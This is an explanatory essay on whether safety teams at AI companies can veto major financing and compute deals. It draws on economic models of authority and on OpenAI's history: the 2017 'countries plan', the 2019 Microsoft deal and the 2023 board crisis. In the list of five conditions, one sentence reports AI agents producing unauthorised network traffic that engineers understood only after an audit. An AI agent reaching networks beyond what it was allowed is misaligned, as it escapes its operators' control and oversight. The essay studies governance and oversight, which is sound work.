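# Do safety teams at AI companies have a veto over major financing and infrastructure deals?

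## What a veto is, and who approves large deals at an AI company

Companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ safety teams whose main job is to assess or reduce the risks of the company's systems. Some of these teams can delay the release of a model. It is less clear whether they have a veto over large financing and infrastructure deals, such as taking on a major investor or building data centres abroad. Those deals matter to safety because they determine how fast the company must grow, whom it owes and where its chips are located.

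These deals are large enough to set a company's direction for years. The news outlet The Information estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026 for compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI models (cited in Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). After Anthropic filed to go public that October, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money in hand at $131 billion. Anthropic has to get the difference from customers or new investors. If a safety team wants to hold back a model in 2028, it will have to make its case while the company owes payments that executives agreed to in 2026.

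### Four degrees of say

If a company plans to lease a large data centre in another country, its head of safety might have any of four degrees of say over the lease.

The least involvement a safety team can have in a deal is notice. Someone tells the head of safety that a lease is coming, or that the chief executive signed it last week, and doesn't expect a reply. Small investors in startups often get little more than this. The legal scholar Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that they may obtain information rights or a board observer, which lets them see some of what the directors do.

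Consultation goes one step further. The chief executive asks for the safety team's view but may ignore it. The head of safety might write a memo about the security of the foreign site, and the chief executive might read it and go ahead with the lease unchanged. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's ordinary shareholders, has a partly consultative role. Anthropic says the trust selects members of the board and advises the board and leadership. The power to choose directors gives the trust's advice some weight, but the company doesn't have to follow that advice on any particular deal.

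A sign-off right means that a decision is not valid until a named person or body has approved it. If the head of safety has a sign-off right over leases, the company cannot sign a lease until the head of safety approves it.

If someone holds a blocking right over a lease, the lease goes ahead unless they object. If they object, it can't go ahead until they change their mind. Investors often hold such rights over a startup's decision to raise more money.

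Sign-off rights and blocking rights are both vetoes. Under a sign-off right, a deal can't go ahead until the holder approves it, so the executives have to bring the holder the papers and answer questions. Under a blocking right, the deal goes ahead unless the holder objects, which requires finding out about it in time. For a safety team that takes no part in negotiations, that difference could matter more than anything else in the veto's wording.

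Rosenbacke and colleagues count the power to recommend a stop, ask for a delay or publish concerns as consultation, not control. They compare a real veto to a rocket launch, where the launch director asks every station in turn and any one of them can hold the rocket by saying "no-go", without having to persuade anyone first.

### Formal and real authority

A formal right to decide can give its holder little control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. They attribute the gap to differences in information.

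In their model a superior and a subordinate choose among several possible projects, or choose none. Neither knows at the start what each project is worth, and each can spend effort to find out. They cannot describe the projects in a contract beforehand, so all the contract can do is say who has the right to choose. Their interests overlap in part: the subordinate's favourite project gives the superior, on average, some fraction of what her own favourite would give. And at least one project is bad enough that nobody would pick blindly. When the superior holds formal authority, her expected payoff is

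$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

Here $E$ is the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth, $e$ is the same chance for the subordinate, $B$ is her gain from her own favourite project, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and $g_P(E)$ is how much the effort of learning reduces her payoff. The important term is the middle one, which covers the case, with probability $(1-E)e$, where the subordinate knows the options and the superior does not. She then approves his proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and refusing it would mean no project at all. The subordinate therefore has real authority in this case, even if the organisation chart gives the decision to the superior.

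Suppose the superior has a 20% chance of being informed and the subordinate has a 90% chance. The subordinate's proposal then goes through on his word alone in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases. If the superior's chance rises to 60%, that figure falls to 36%, even though her formal rights haven't changed.

One of the paper's examples is a board of directors and its chief executive. The executives have usually spent months dealing with the other party, while most directors have other jobs. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior with too many matters to oversee investigates each one less. They also show that she is more likely to approve a decision after a cursory look when it is urgent. They remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually end up rubber-stamping the annual report. Directors asked to approve a data-centre contract that closes on Friday are in much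 the same position.

A formal right to refuse can be useful even to someone who is badly informed. The rubber-stamp result assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the superior, and in a footnote the two economists relax that assumption. If one of the projects would harm her, and she can verify what the subordinate shows her, she can refuse to approve anything until he produces evidence that rules the harmful project out, even if she knows nothing about the projects herself. This is probably the best argument for giving a safety team a sign-off right over deals it does not understand well. The team could withhold approval until the executives had shown it, for example, who would have physical access to the chips.

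The same paper also contains an opposing argument, that a subordinate whose aims differ widely from his superior's does better to withhold information the superior could use to overrule him. He talks more freely to someone who has no power over his choice. Executives who expect a safety team to object may therefore tell it less if it has a veto than if it can only advise, unless the rule granting the veto also requires them to disclose.

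Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that safety teams are unlikely to be given the formal right to decide on large deals. In the model, a superior delegates decisions that matter little to her, or that she trusts the other party to make as she would. Aghion and Tirole also observe that companies have traditionally made long-term investment decisions centrally, and multi-year compute contracts are a clear example of such decisions.

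### Five conditions for a veto that works

Rosenbacke and colleagues list authority, information, independence and time among the things a person needs to control an AI company's decisions. Applying their list to a veto over deals gives five requirements.

- The decision is in scope. A right to stop model releases does not reach a lease or a share sale. Even the stop authority that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for outside supervisors covers large training runs, the release of highly capable models and AI agents that operate outside a test environment. It does not list financing.
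- Somebody tells the holder in time. In one variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior can reverse a project after it has started, but at a cost, and she does so only when the project is bad enough to justify that cost. A signed contract with penalties works in the same way. The later the holder hears of it, the worse the deal has to be before stopping it looks sensible.
- The holder has enough information to see the problem. Access alone may not be enough. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 and grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.
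- The holder can refuse without punishment. Toyota's assembly lines have a cord that any worker may pull to stop the factory, and nobody may penalise the worker for pulling it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the same protection for people who object at AI companies, and want objectors whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through.
- Nobody can overrule the holder. This has to include going around the refusal, for instance by dismissing the holder and appointing someone more agreeable.

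Now suppose a deal comes along that a well-informed safety team would want to stop. The chance that its veto does stop the deal is the product of five probabilities, each one conditional on the earlier requirements having held:

$$P(\text{stopped}) = p_{\text{scope}} \times p_{\text{time}} \times p_{\text{information}} \times p_{\text{no punishment}} \times p_{\text{no overruling}}$$

The following numbers are illustrative, not measured. If each of the five requirements has a 0.9 chance of being met, the product is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, so the veto fails about two times in five even though each requirement is likely to be met. If the team usually hears of deals late and the second figure drops to 0.2, the product falls to about 0.13, and perfecting the other four requirements would raise it only to 0.2. An overall chance of 0.9 would require a chance of about 0.98 for each of the five.

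This calculation leaves out deals that never reach the veto holder because somebody expected a refusal. Executives who know that the head of safety will turn down a site without proper security have a reason to ask the landlord for security first, or to look elsewhere. If that happens with 30% of the bad deals (another invented figure), and the veto catches 59% of the rest, the company avoids about 71% of the bad deals. But if the veto works only 13% of the time, negotiators have little reason to anticipate it. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly argue that a regulator's warning carries little force when its recipients know that no order will follow. Their example is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

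The number of vetoes is poor evidence for or against a safety team's influence. If a team has never blocked a deal, the company might take it seriously or might never consult it. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures authority by counting refusals has to correct for proposals that people never made because they expected them to be refused. Rosenbacke and colleagues would look at how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was necessary. For deals, that means looking for terms dropped, partners replaced or clauses added after a safety team objected.

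### The ordinary path of a large deal

A large deal normally starts with a few executives. The chief executive or the head of finance sounds out the other side and settles the main terms, often under a confidentiality agreement that limits who knows about the deal. Lawyers turn those terms into contracts. The executives then take the contracts to the board, which can approve them, reject them or send them back, though the price and the partner are usually settled by then.

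*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes who approves major decisions at a venture-backed startup. The board hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets and pay, and gives guidance on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. Investors normally get board seats as a condition of investing. They also buy preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack, commonly including a veto over certain significant corporate actions. A contract term that grants such a veto is called an investor consent right. Microsoft acquired one with its early investment in OpenAI.

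Consent rights show that a party without a majority can hold a working veto over financing, and that companies can operate under one. Weiss explains that founders agree to these rights because investors, who know far less about the business, want protection against founders' self-dealing and honest mistakes. He gives the example of investors who veto a new financing round because they suspect the founders of favouring a venture firm that backed the founders' previous company, or of being too anxious to close to notice better offers. But an investor might also veto a round on good terms in order to lead it instead, or because it fails to see what a new partner would bring. A safety team could similarly block a harmless deal because it misjudged the risk.

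Investors can refuse to invest while the parties are writing a company's rules, which gives them leverage that safety teams mostly lack. Safety staff can threaten to resign, which may be a serious threat if enough valuable people join in, but they seldom take part in the negotiations when a company is drafting its charter.

Investors and compute suppliers also have power that isn't written into any contract. Venture investors pay in stages, so a startup that is running out of cash has to keep them content, and a technology company that supplies both capital and computing power can have even more leverage. Weiss describes a case in which a guardian with full formal control and perfect motives still gives in to an investor. A product would be worth 5 units to society as it stands and 15 with an extra safety feature, but the company's only investor threatens to cut off funding unless the product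 is released at once. If the company fails, society gets 0, so the guardian releases the product without the feature, and society loses 10 units compared with what it would have gotten if the guardian had been free to choose. If the product had been worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the guardian would have let the company fail, and the loss would have been 5.

The example is extreme because the company has only one source of money and the threat is believable. A company with $131 billion in hand and several suppliers has more room to refuse. Still, the example shows why deals in particular matter. A safety team with a strong veto over releases might find it hard to use once the company depends on a partner who wants the release, so it is better to object earlier, when the company is considering the deal that would create that dependence.

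### Where safety teams sit

The ordinary approval process for a deal has no step that belongs to a safety team. Some boards have a committee with safety in its name, but its members are directors. Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, is also a committee of the company's nonprofit board. Safety staff may brief these committees but do not vote on them.

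Safety staff usually report to a research executive or the chief executive. OpenAI changed its arrangement in July 2026, when its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told colleagues he was leaving. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, which relays a report by Wired. The change follows a long series of safety departures and disbanded teams, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks from models, that month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

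There are arguments for and against merging safety with research. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told Wired that the merger would give safety work an earlier and more direct part in "key model, product and launch decisions". If so, safety staff would learn about problems sooner, which would help with two of the five requirements for a veto. But they would be less independent, because their manager now also answers for research progress. That conflict of interest is sharper for a compute deal than for a release, because the new chips are for research.

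Chen's list of decisions does not include deals, and neither do the duties that OpenAI has advertised. In December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on a job listing for a head of preparedness, who would work in the Safety Systems organisation and run the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. The duties included developing threat models, evaluating what the models can do, and setting risk thresholds. Job listings and press statements are weak evidence of what people do in practice, and a head of preparedness whom the chief executive trusts might well influence a data-centre contract. But they would have no formal right to that influence, and the chief executive could stop asking for their advice at any time.

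## OpenAI's early fundraising, 2017 to 2019

In OpenAI's first few years, when it was a small research group funded by donations, its staff began objecting to how it raised money. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015 and agreed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers lists this among the undisputed facts in a 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in total.

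By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. That August an OpenAI bot beat an elite human player at a video game. Sutskever testified at a trial in 2026 that the win persuaded the founders they would "need a big computer". He said they discussed "lots of outlandish ideas" for getting one (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. The founders could not agree on a structure, and in September Musk told the others he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. He left the board in February 2018.

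Most of the public evidence about what staff objected to in these years comes from one article, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The Newyorker in April 2026. Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *OpenAI #16*. According to Tech Brew, the reporters drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of private notes by Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former safety lead and now the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei took the notes while he still worked at OpenAI, before he had a rival company to promote. But he was in conflict with Altman for part of that time, so the notes can't be treated as a neutral record.

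### The countries plan

Farrow and Marantz report that in the summer of 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. When the officials pressed him for evidence, he said, "I've heard things." Altman says he does not recall describing China's efforts in exactly this way.

OpenAI's executives also discussed making governments compete to fund the company, an idea that became known internally as the "countries plan". Page Hedley, a policy adviser, had presented ways to avoid a global arms race in AI. Brockman reportedly proposed instead that OpenAI make money from the rivalry between governments, possibly by getting them, including China and Russia, to bid against each other.

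Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described Brockman's goal as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. For example, with invented payoffs for two governments, both stay at 0 if neither funds OpenAI. A government that funds it alone gains an edge worth 2 after costs, while the other falls behind and loses 6. If both fund it, neither gets an edge and each loses 3. Funding OpenAI is the better choice whatever the other government does (2 instead of 0, or −3 instead of −6), so both do it and end up worse off than if OpenAI had never asked. The loss of 6 corresponds to Clark's remark that the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

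Hedley was aghast. Hedley told the reporters that nobody in the discussion disputed that the technology might be the most destructive ever invented, and the question was "what if we sold it to Putin?" Hedley hoped the idea would fade, as outlandish brainstorming ideas often do. Instead the executives seemed to get more excited about it, according to several people involved and documents from the time. Staff heard the details at a company meeting, and executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor. Later that month several employees talked about quitting, and the executives abandoned the plan.

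OpenAI disputes this. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against each other* reports that the company called the characterisation "ridiculous" and described high-level talk about frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations". Brockman says he was not serious.

Both sides could be partly right, because "serious" can mean many things. A plan that executives explain to the whole company and raise with a donor is more than a joke, but the reported steps fall well short of an offer to any government. The two named witnesses are former employees, and Clark is now head of policy at Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in how OpenAI looks. The documents from the time are stronger evidence and the main reason to believe that the plan was more than idle talk.

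It is less certain that the threat of resignations ended the plan. The timing fits, and Hedley's explanation is that Altman "would lose staff", which always weighed more with him than the chance of a war between great powers. But Hedley was an adviser interpreting Altman's motives. The donor might also have been unenthusiastic, or the executives might have noticed how hard it would be for an American nonprofit to take money from Russia and China at once. Still, losing staff would have hurt OpenAI in those years. Altman had told early recruits that it would remain a pure nonprofit, and programmers had taken significant pay cuts to join. People who accept less money for a mission are more likely to leave over it, and their replacements might have wanted market pay.

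None of these employees had a right to be consulted about fundraising, so the first of the five conditions for a working veto, that the decision is in scope, did not hold. The other four conditions mostly held. Staff heard about the plan before OpenAI had signed anything, and they didn't need specialist knowledge to see the danger. People who are ready to quit have less to fear from punishment. Altman could have gone ahead over their objections, but he couldn't have stopped them from quitting.

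### The for-profit structure and Karnofsky's vote

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board kept control, and investors' returns were capped. Fortune (2019) reported that the cap for the first backers was 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company.

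Holden Karnofsky, a member of the nonprofit's board, objected that the new structure severely undervalued the nonprofit. One possible reason for this view is the overall cap on profits, which was "north of $250 billion" according to the court record. The nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after the company had reached the cap. If the cap were exactly $250 billion, the nonprofit would get no residual return from total profits of $200 billion, and $1.75 trillion from profits of $2 trillion. OpenAI held in 2019 that AGI would certainly be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would go to the nonprofit. That is a good answer if OpenAI succeeds on an enormous scale, but a poor one if it becomes merely a very profitable company, because investors would then take nearly everything.

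Accounts differ on whether Karnofsky then voted against the structure or abstained. According to notes from the time that Farrow and Marantz cite, he said "I can't do that in good faith" and voted against it. An attorney for the board then said that his dissent "might be a flag to investigate further" whether the structure was legitimate. The minutes record his vote as an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI gave the reporters the minutes and told them that several employees recall him abstaining.

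It isn't clear who is right. The minutes can't settle the matter because they are the document in dispute. The remaining evidence is one set of notes, which conflicts with the memories of several employees. Both sides have an interest in the matter, since the employees worked for the company whose records are in question and Karnofsky is Amodei's brother-in-law.

The structure went ahead either way. But a dissenting vote can matter even when it fails, because it gives a regulator or judge who later reads the minutes much more reason than an abstention would to ask what worried the director. If the attorney did make that remark, someone in the room understood this at the time.

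### Microsoft's billion dollars

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the new company, OpenAI LP, in return for rights to as much as $20 billion of its profits. A second agreement committed Microsoft to building a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and made Microsoft OpenAI's only cloud supplier. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one model for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

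Amodei's main worry was how this deal would affect OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles it first published in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping another project if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously, and comes close to building AGI first. Insiders called this promise "merge and assist". OpenAI's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

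The promise is meant to prevent a race. Two labs close to AGI each have a reason to skip safety tests in order to finish first. If the lab that is behind will join the leader, the leader can slow down without being overtaken.

Before the Microsoft deal closed, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the charter's merge-and-assist clause at the top. Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud, pointing to the text, and eventually had another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

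He had reason to be alarmed by the provision. If a rival lab pulled ahead and OpenAI's board decided that the charter applied, the simplest way to hand over researchers, models and computing power would be to merge. Microsoft would then have to agree to let a company whose profits it was counting on be absorbed by a competitor, perhaps one that bought its computing from Google or Amazon.

Eighty per cent may be too high, though. OpenAI could stop training new models, or lend its researchers to the other lab, without merging with anyone. The promise was also weak before Microsoft arrived, because OpenAI would decide whether a rival was safe enough to deserve help. Investors commonly want a say over mergers, so Microsoft could have asked for one for ordinary commercial reasons, without thinking about the charter, although the effect on the charter would be the same.

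The account of the confrontation is based on the notes and memory of Amodei, who now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals. An unnamed colleague is the only other reported witness to the exchange over the text. In his reply, Altman neither denied the account nor confirmed any of it.

The lawsuit provides some evidence about whether the 2019 agreements let Microsoft block a merger, but does not settle the question. The judge's summary of the agreements does not mention such a right, but this is only weak evidence against it because she was summarising what mattered to Musk's claims. At the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described three investments between 2019 and 2023. Piedmont Exedra reports that through them Microsoft obtained a right to participate in "major decisions" affecting its commercialisation of the technology. This right gave Microsoft contractual influence over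 OpenAI's decisions, but Microsoft may not have obtained it in 2019, and it may be weaker than a right to block. The court dismissed Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided OpenAI's alleged wrongdoing, according to Michigan Public (2026), but that claim concerned duties to donors, not what Altman had promised Amodei.

Fortune (2025) describes investors in the same OpenAI structure as having no voting rights over management decisions. This is compatible with Amodei's account, because an investor with no vote on how a company is run can still hold a consent right over one particular step.

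Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that safety staff discovered how much of OpenAI's technology Altman had promised to Microsoft. Nadella testified that access to the technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, which makes it plausible that the promises were large. OpenAI was more reassuring in public, telling Fortune in July 2019 that if licensing some of its technology was "contrary to the mission, we won't do it". That implies OpenAI would make the decision, but a signed licence gives Microsoft its own claim to the technology. A safety team that later wants to hold back a model covered by the licence may have to persuade both companies.

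Microsoft did accept one important limit. OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to new technology by deciding that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, a report in The Information by Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati. Safety terms are probably easiest to obtain while the other side thinks they will never apply. Years later, when AGI seemed closer, the two companies were fighting over the provision.

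The merge-and-assist promise has lasted longer than the original deal. In an October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that its restructured for-profit company would publish the charter. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that pressed for limits on the restructuring, counts the promise among the commitments that remain. But publishing the charter does not show which investors could prevent OpenAI from keeping its promise to assist a rival.

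### Why staff stopped one plan and not the other

Amodei was in a much stronger position than the opponents of the countries plan. He led the safety team, and Altman, the chief executive, had accepted his first demand. On that one term he had something close to a right to sign off, although it depended entirely on Altman's word.

Amodei's objection failed mainly because of timing. Altman agreed to a principle, and then the text of the contract changed. We can't tell from the published accounts whether Altman knew about the change, forgot it or concealed it, but Amodei's position was the same either way. He understood the problem as soon as he read the provision, but by then the deal was nearly done, and reopening it would have put $1 billion and a supercomputer at risk. For his objection to succeed, he would have needed to see each draft as it changed and to have the right to refuse the final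 version, but he had neither.

The number of employees willing to object probably mattered too. Any employee could understand what was wrong with offering AGI to the highest bidder, and several were ready to leave over it. The merger provision was a clause in a long contract, and its importance was clear only to someone who knew the charter well and had thought about how a race between labs might end, so resignations over it would have been much harder to organise. OpenAI also had less to lose by abandoning the countries plan, since no government had yet offered any money.

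There is some disputed evidence about whether Amodei could object without being punished. His notes describe a meeting some months after the confrontation, to which Altman summoned him and his sister Daniela, who worked in safety and policy. Altman told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela brought in the executive, who denied having said this, and Altman then denied having made the claim, according to a person briefed on the exchange. Altman says he accused them only of "political behavior". Even on his account, he was reprimanding two people who worked on safety for their behavior inside the company. Neither version ties the reprimand to the Microsoft contract, so it is only weak evidence that Amodei was punished for that objection.

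The Amodeis and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic, by which time OpenAI had already signed the Microsoft contract. Microsoft went on to invest another $2 billion in March 2021, and OpenAI gave it broader rights to commercialise the technology.

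## The OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive in November 2023

After the Amodeis left, OpenAI's safety staff still had no right to approve its deals, but the nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive who made them. No safety-minded body at an AI company has held a stronger formal power. The directors had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success and even its survival. They fired Sam Altman in November 2023 but agreed within five days to reinstate him.

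The board's power to dismiss the chief executive is not a veto over any particular deal, since the next chief executive might sign the same contract. The power works mostly as a threat. A chief executive who believes the directors could actually fire him has a reason to tell them the truth and to drop plans they would strongly oppose.

The board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The three outside directors were Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora. Sutskever was the only director who also ran a safety team. He and Jan Leike led the superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under human control. Any four directors could remove the other two in writing, without a meeting or a warning.

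### Release reviews that worried the board

OpenAI had an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed new models before release. The directors relied largely on Altman to report its decisions. In December 2022 he assured them that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4, a model OpenAI was about to release. Toner asked for the documents, which showed that the panel had not approved the two most contested features, one that let users train the model further for their own tasks and one that deployed it as a personal assistant. Her request was what Aghion and Tirole advise for a badly informed superior, who should demand evidence before approving anything.

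As McCauley left that meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an OpenAI model to the public there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefing. Farrow and Marantz describe the model as an early version of ChatGPT. According to NeuronFeed, however, former safety employee Rosie Campbell testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 through its Bing search engine.

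After GPT-4 came out, Leike wrote to members of the board that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission". He thought the company put products and revenue first, research on more capable models second, and safety third.

Leike's team had trouble getting the chips it needed. In 2023 OpenAI had promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured to date, which might have been worth more than $1 billion. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. The promise covered only compute already secured, so it would have amounted to 10% of the total if OpenAI had since doubled its compute, but the team still got far less than OpenAI had promised. Its researchers believed that the company was saving the better chips for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief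 technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If the head of a safety team can't get the compute that the company has publicly promised, he is unlikely to have much say over where it builds data centres.

The last dispute was over GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Altman apparently told Murati that the model did not need safety approval, citing Jason Kwon, the general counsel. When she asked Kwon on Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression." An OpenAI representative later said the matter was "not a big deal".

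After the trial, there is good evidence that Altman misdescribed the legal advice, but much less that GPT-4 Turbo skipped its safety review. Murati testified under oath that Altman's statement about the advice was false, as Futurism's *Under Oath* also reports. But Sutskever, who had described the episode in a memo to the other directors, admitted in a 2025 deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety panel or whether Altman had opposed that. He had relied on Murati and never spoken to Kwon. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, assumed that Musk's side would prove that Altman had released the model without a review. He said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

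None of these lapses caused a security crisis, and an optimistic director could have excused each as a misunderstanding, but the directors worried more about what else they hadn't heard. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Altman had not told them about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, California Insider reports. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict did not settle who was right.

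### The five days

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it was not feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several directors left for unrelated reasons. At the request of the outside directors, Sutskever compiled a memo on Altman's alleged dishonesty. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that the memo ran to 52 pages. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing message and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way" to make the discussions go away.

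On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document and many of the messages that followed.

On Friday, Sutskever read Altman a short statement over a video call. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Fortune, 2023), but gave no examples. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit that the directors ran as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned that the directors would dismiss Altman moments before they did. Brockman, whom the board had removed as chairman, resigned hours later.

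The venture firm Thrive was about to close a large investment in OpenAI that valued the company at $86 billion and would let many employees sell shares worth millions. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go through only if he returned.

On Saturday the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He did not know what the obstacles were, so his testimony leaves open whether they included Microsoft's right to block a merger, which Dario Amodei says he found in the 2019 contract.

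By Sunday the directors were negotiating with Altman, but that night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. By then Murati was trying to bring Altman back. At about 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman texted her to ask whether things looked good or bad, and she answered that they looked "directionally very bad."

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff to work under Altman. More than 750 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. The signatories included Murati, whose name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal four days earlier.

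On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard. Altman had texted Nadella the same line-up: "bret, larry summers, adam as the board and me as ceo". WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports Nadella's testimony that he and his Microsoft colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors. The group vetoed at least two of them, though Nadella described its input as suggestions. Microsoft had a good deal of real authority over the choice during those few days, even though it had no formal right to choose a nonprofit's directors.

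### How the share sale worked against the board

Nobody had the right to overrule the directors, but they gave way because the company would probably have collapsed otherwise. The pending investment was one reason so many people were ready to let that happen.

Take an employee who owns 0.001% of OpenAI. At Thrive's price her shares are worth $860,000, and suppose she could sell them all. If Altman stays away, the sale is off and she holds shares that she can't easily sell, in a company that may lose its staff. She might value them at a fifth of the price, or $172,000. Altman's return is then worth $688,000 to her, whatever she thinks of his honesty. (The holding and the discount are invented, but the valuation is real.)

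An employee who threatens to resign would normally risk her salary as well as her shares. Microsoft's job offer removed most of the risk to her salary. The threat also became more attractive as more people made it. If only 50 colleagues plan to leave, she can stay and hope that a new chief executive will revive the share sale. Once 700 have said they will go, her shares are worth little unless the board gives in, so even an employee who agrees with the directors has a reason to sign.

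Investors had similar reasons to back Altman. Thrive was about to pay a price that made sense only if OpenAI kept its researchers, and Microsoft had already invested billions of dollars in the company. Thrive made its money conditional on Altman's return, which gave employees a direct stake in the outcome. Microsoft offered the employees jobs, so the work could continue under Altman whatever the board decided.

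Employees also had reasons besides money to sign. Many liked Altman, and colleagues called those who hesitated and pleaded with them. Campbell, who worked on safety, signed because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. The published evidence doesn't show how many people signed for each reason. But in 2017 a threat to resign had probably helped to stop the countries plan, whereas in 2023, when many employees owned shares, the same kind of threat restored Altman, who raised the company's money.

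The directors were in nearly the position of Weiss's guardian, who should let the company fail only if the company would do more harm than good. They disagreed about whether that was true of OpenAI. When executives warned that the company would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought it definitely was not. Microsoft's offer made holding out less attractive than in Weiss's example, because if OpenAI had collapsed, many of the same people would have continued the same work at Microsoft, without a nonprofit board above them.

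### The WilmerHale review

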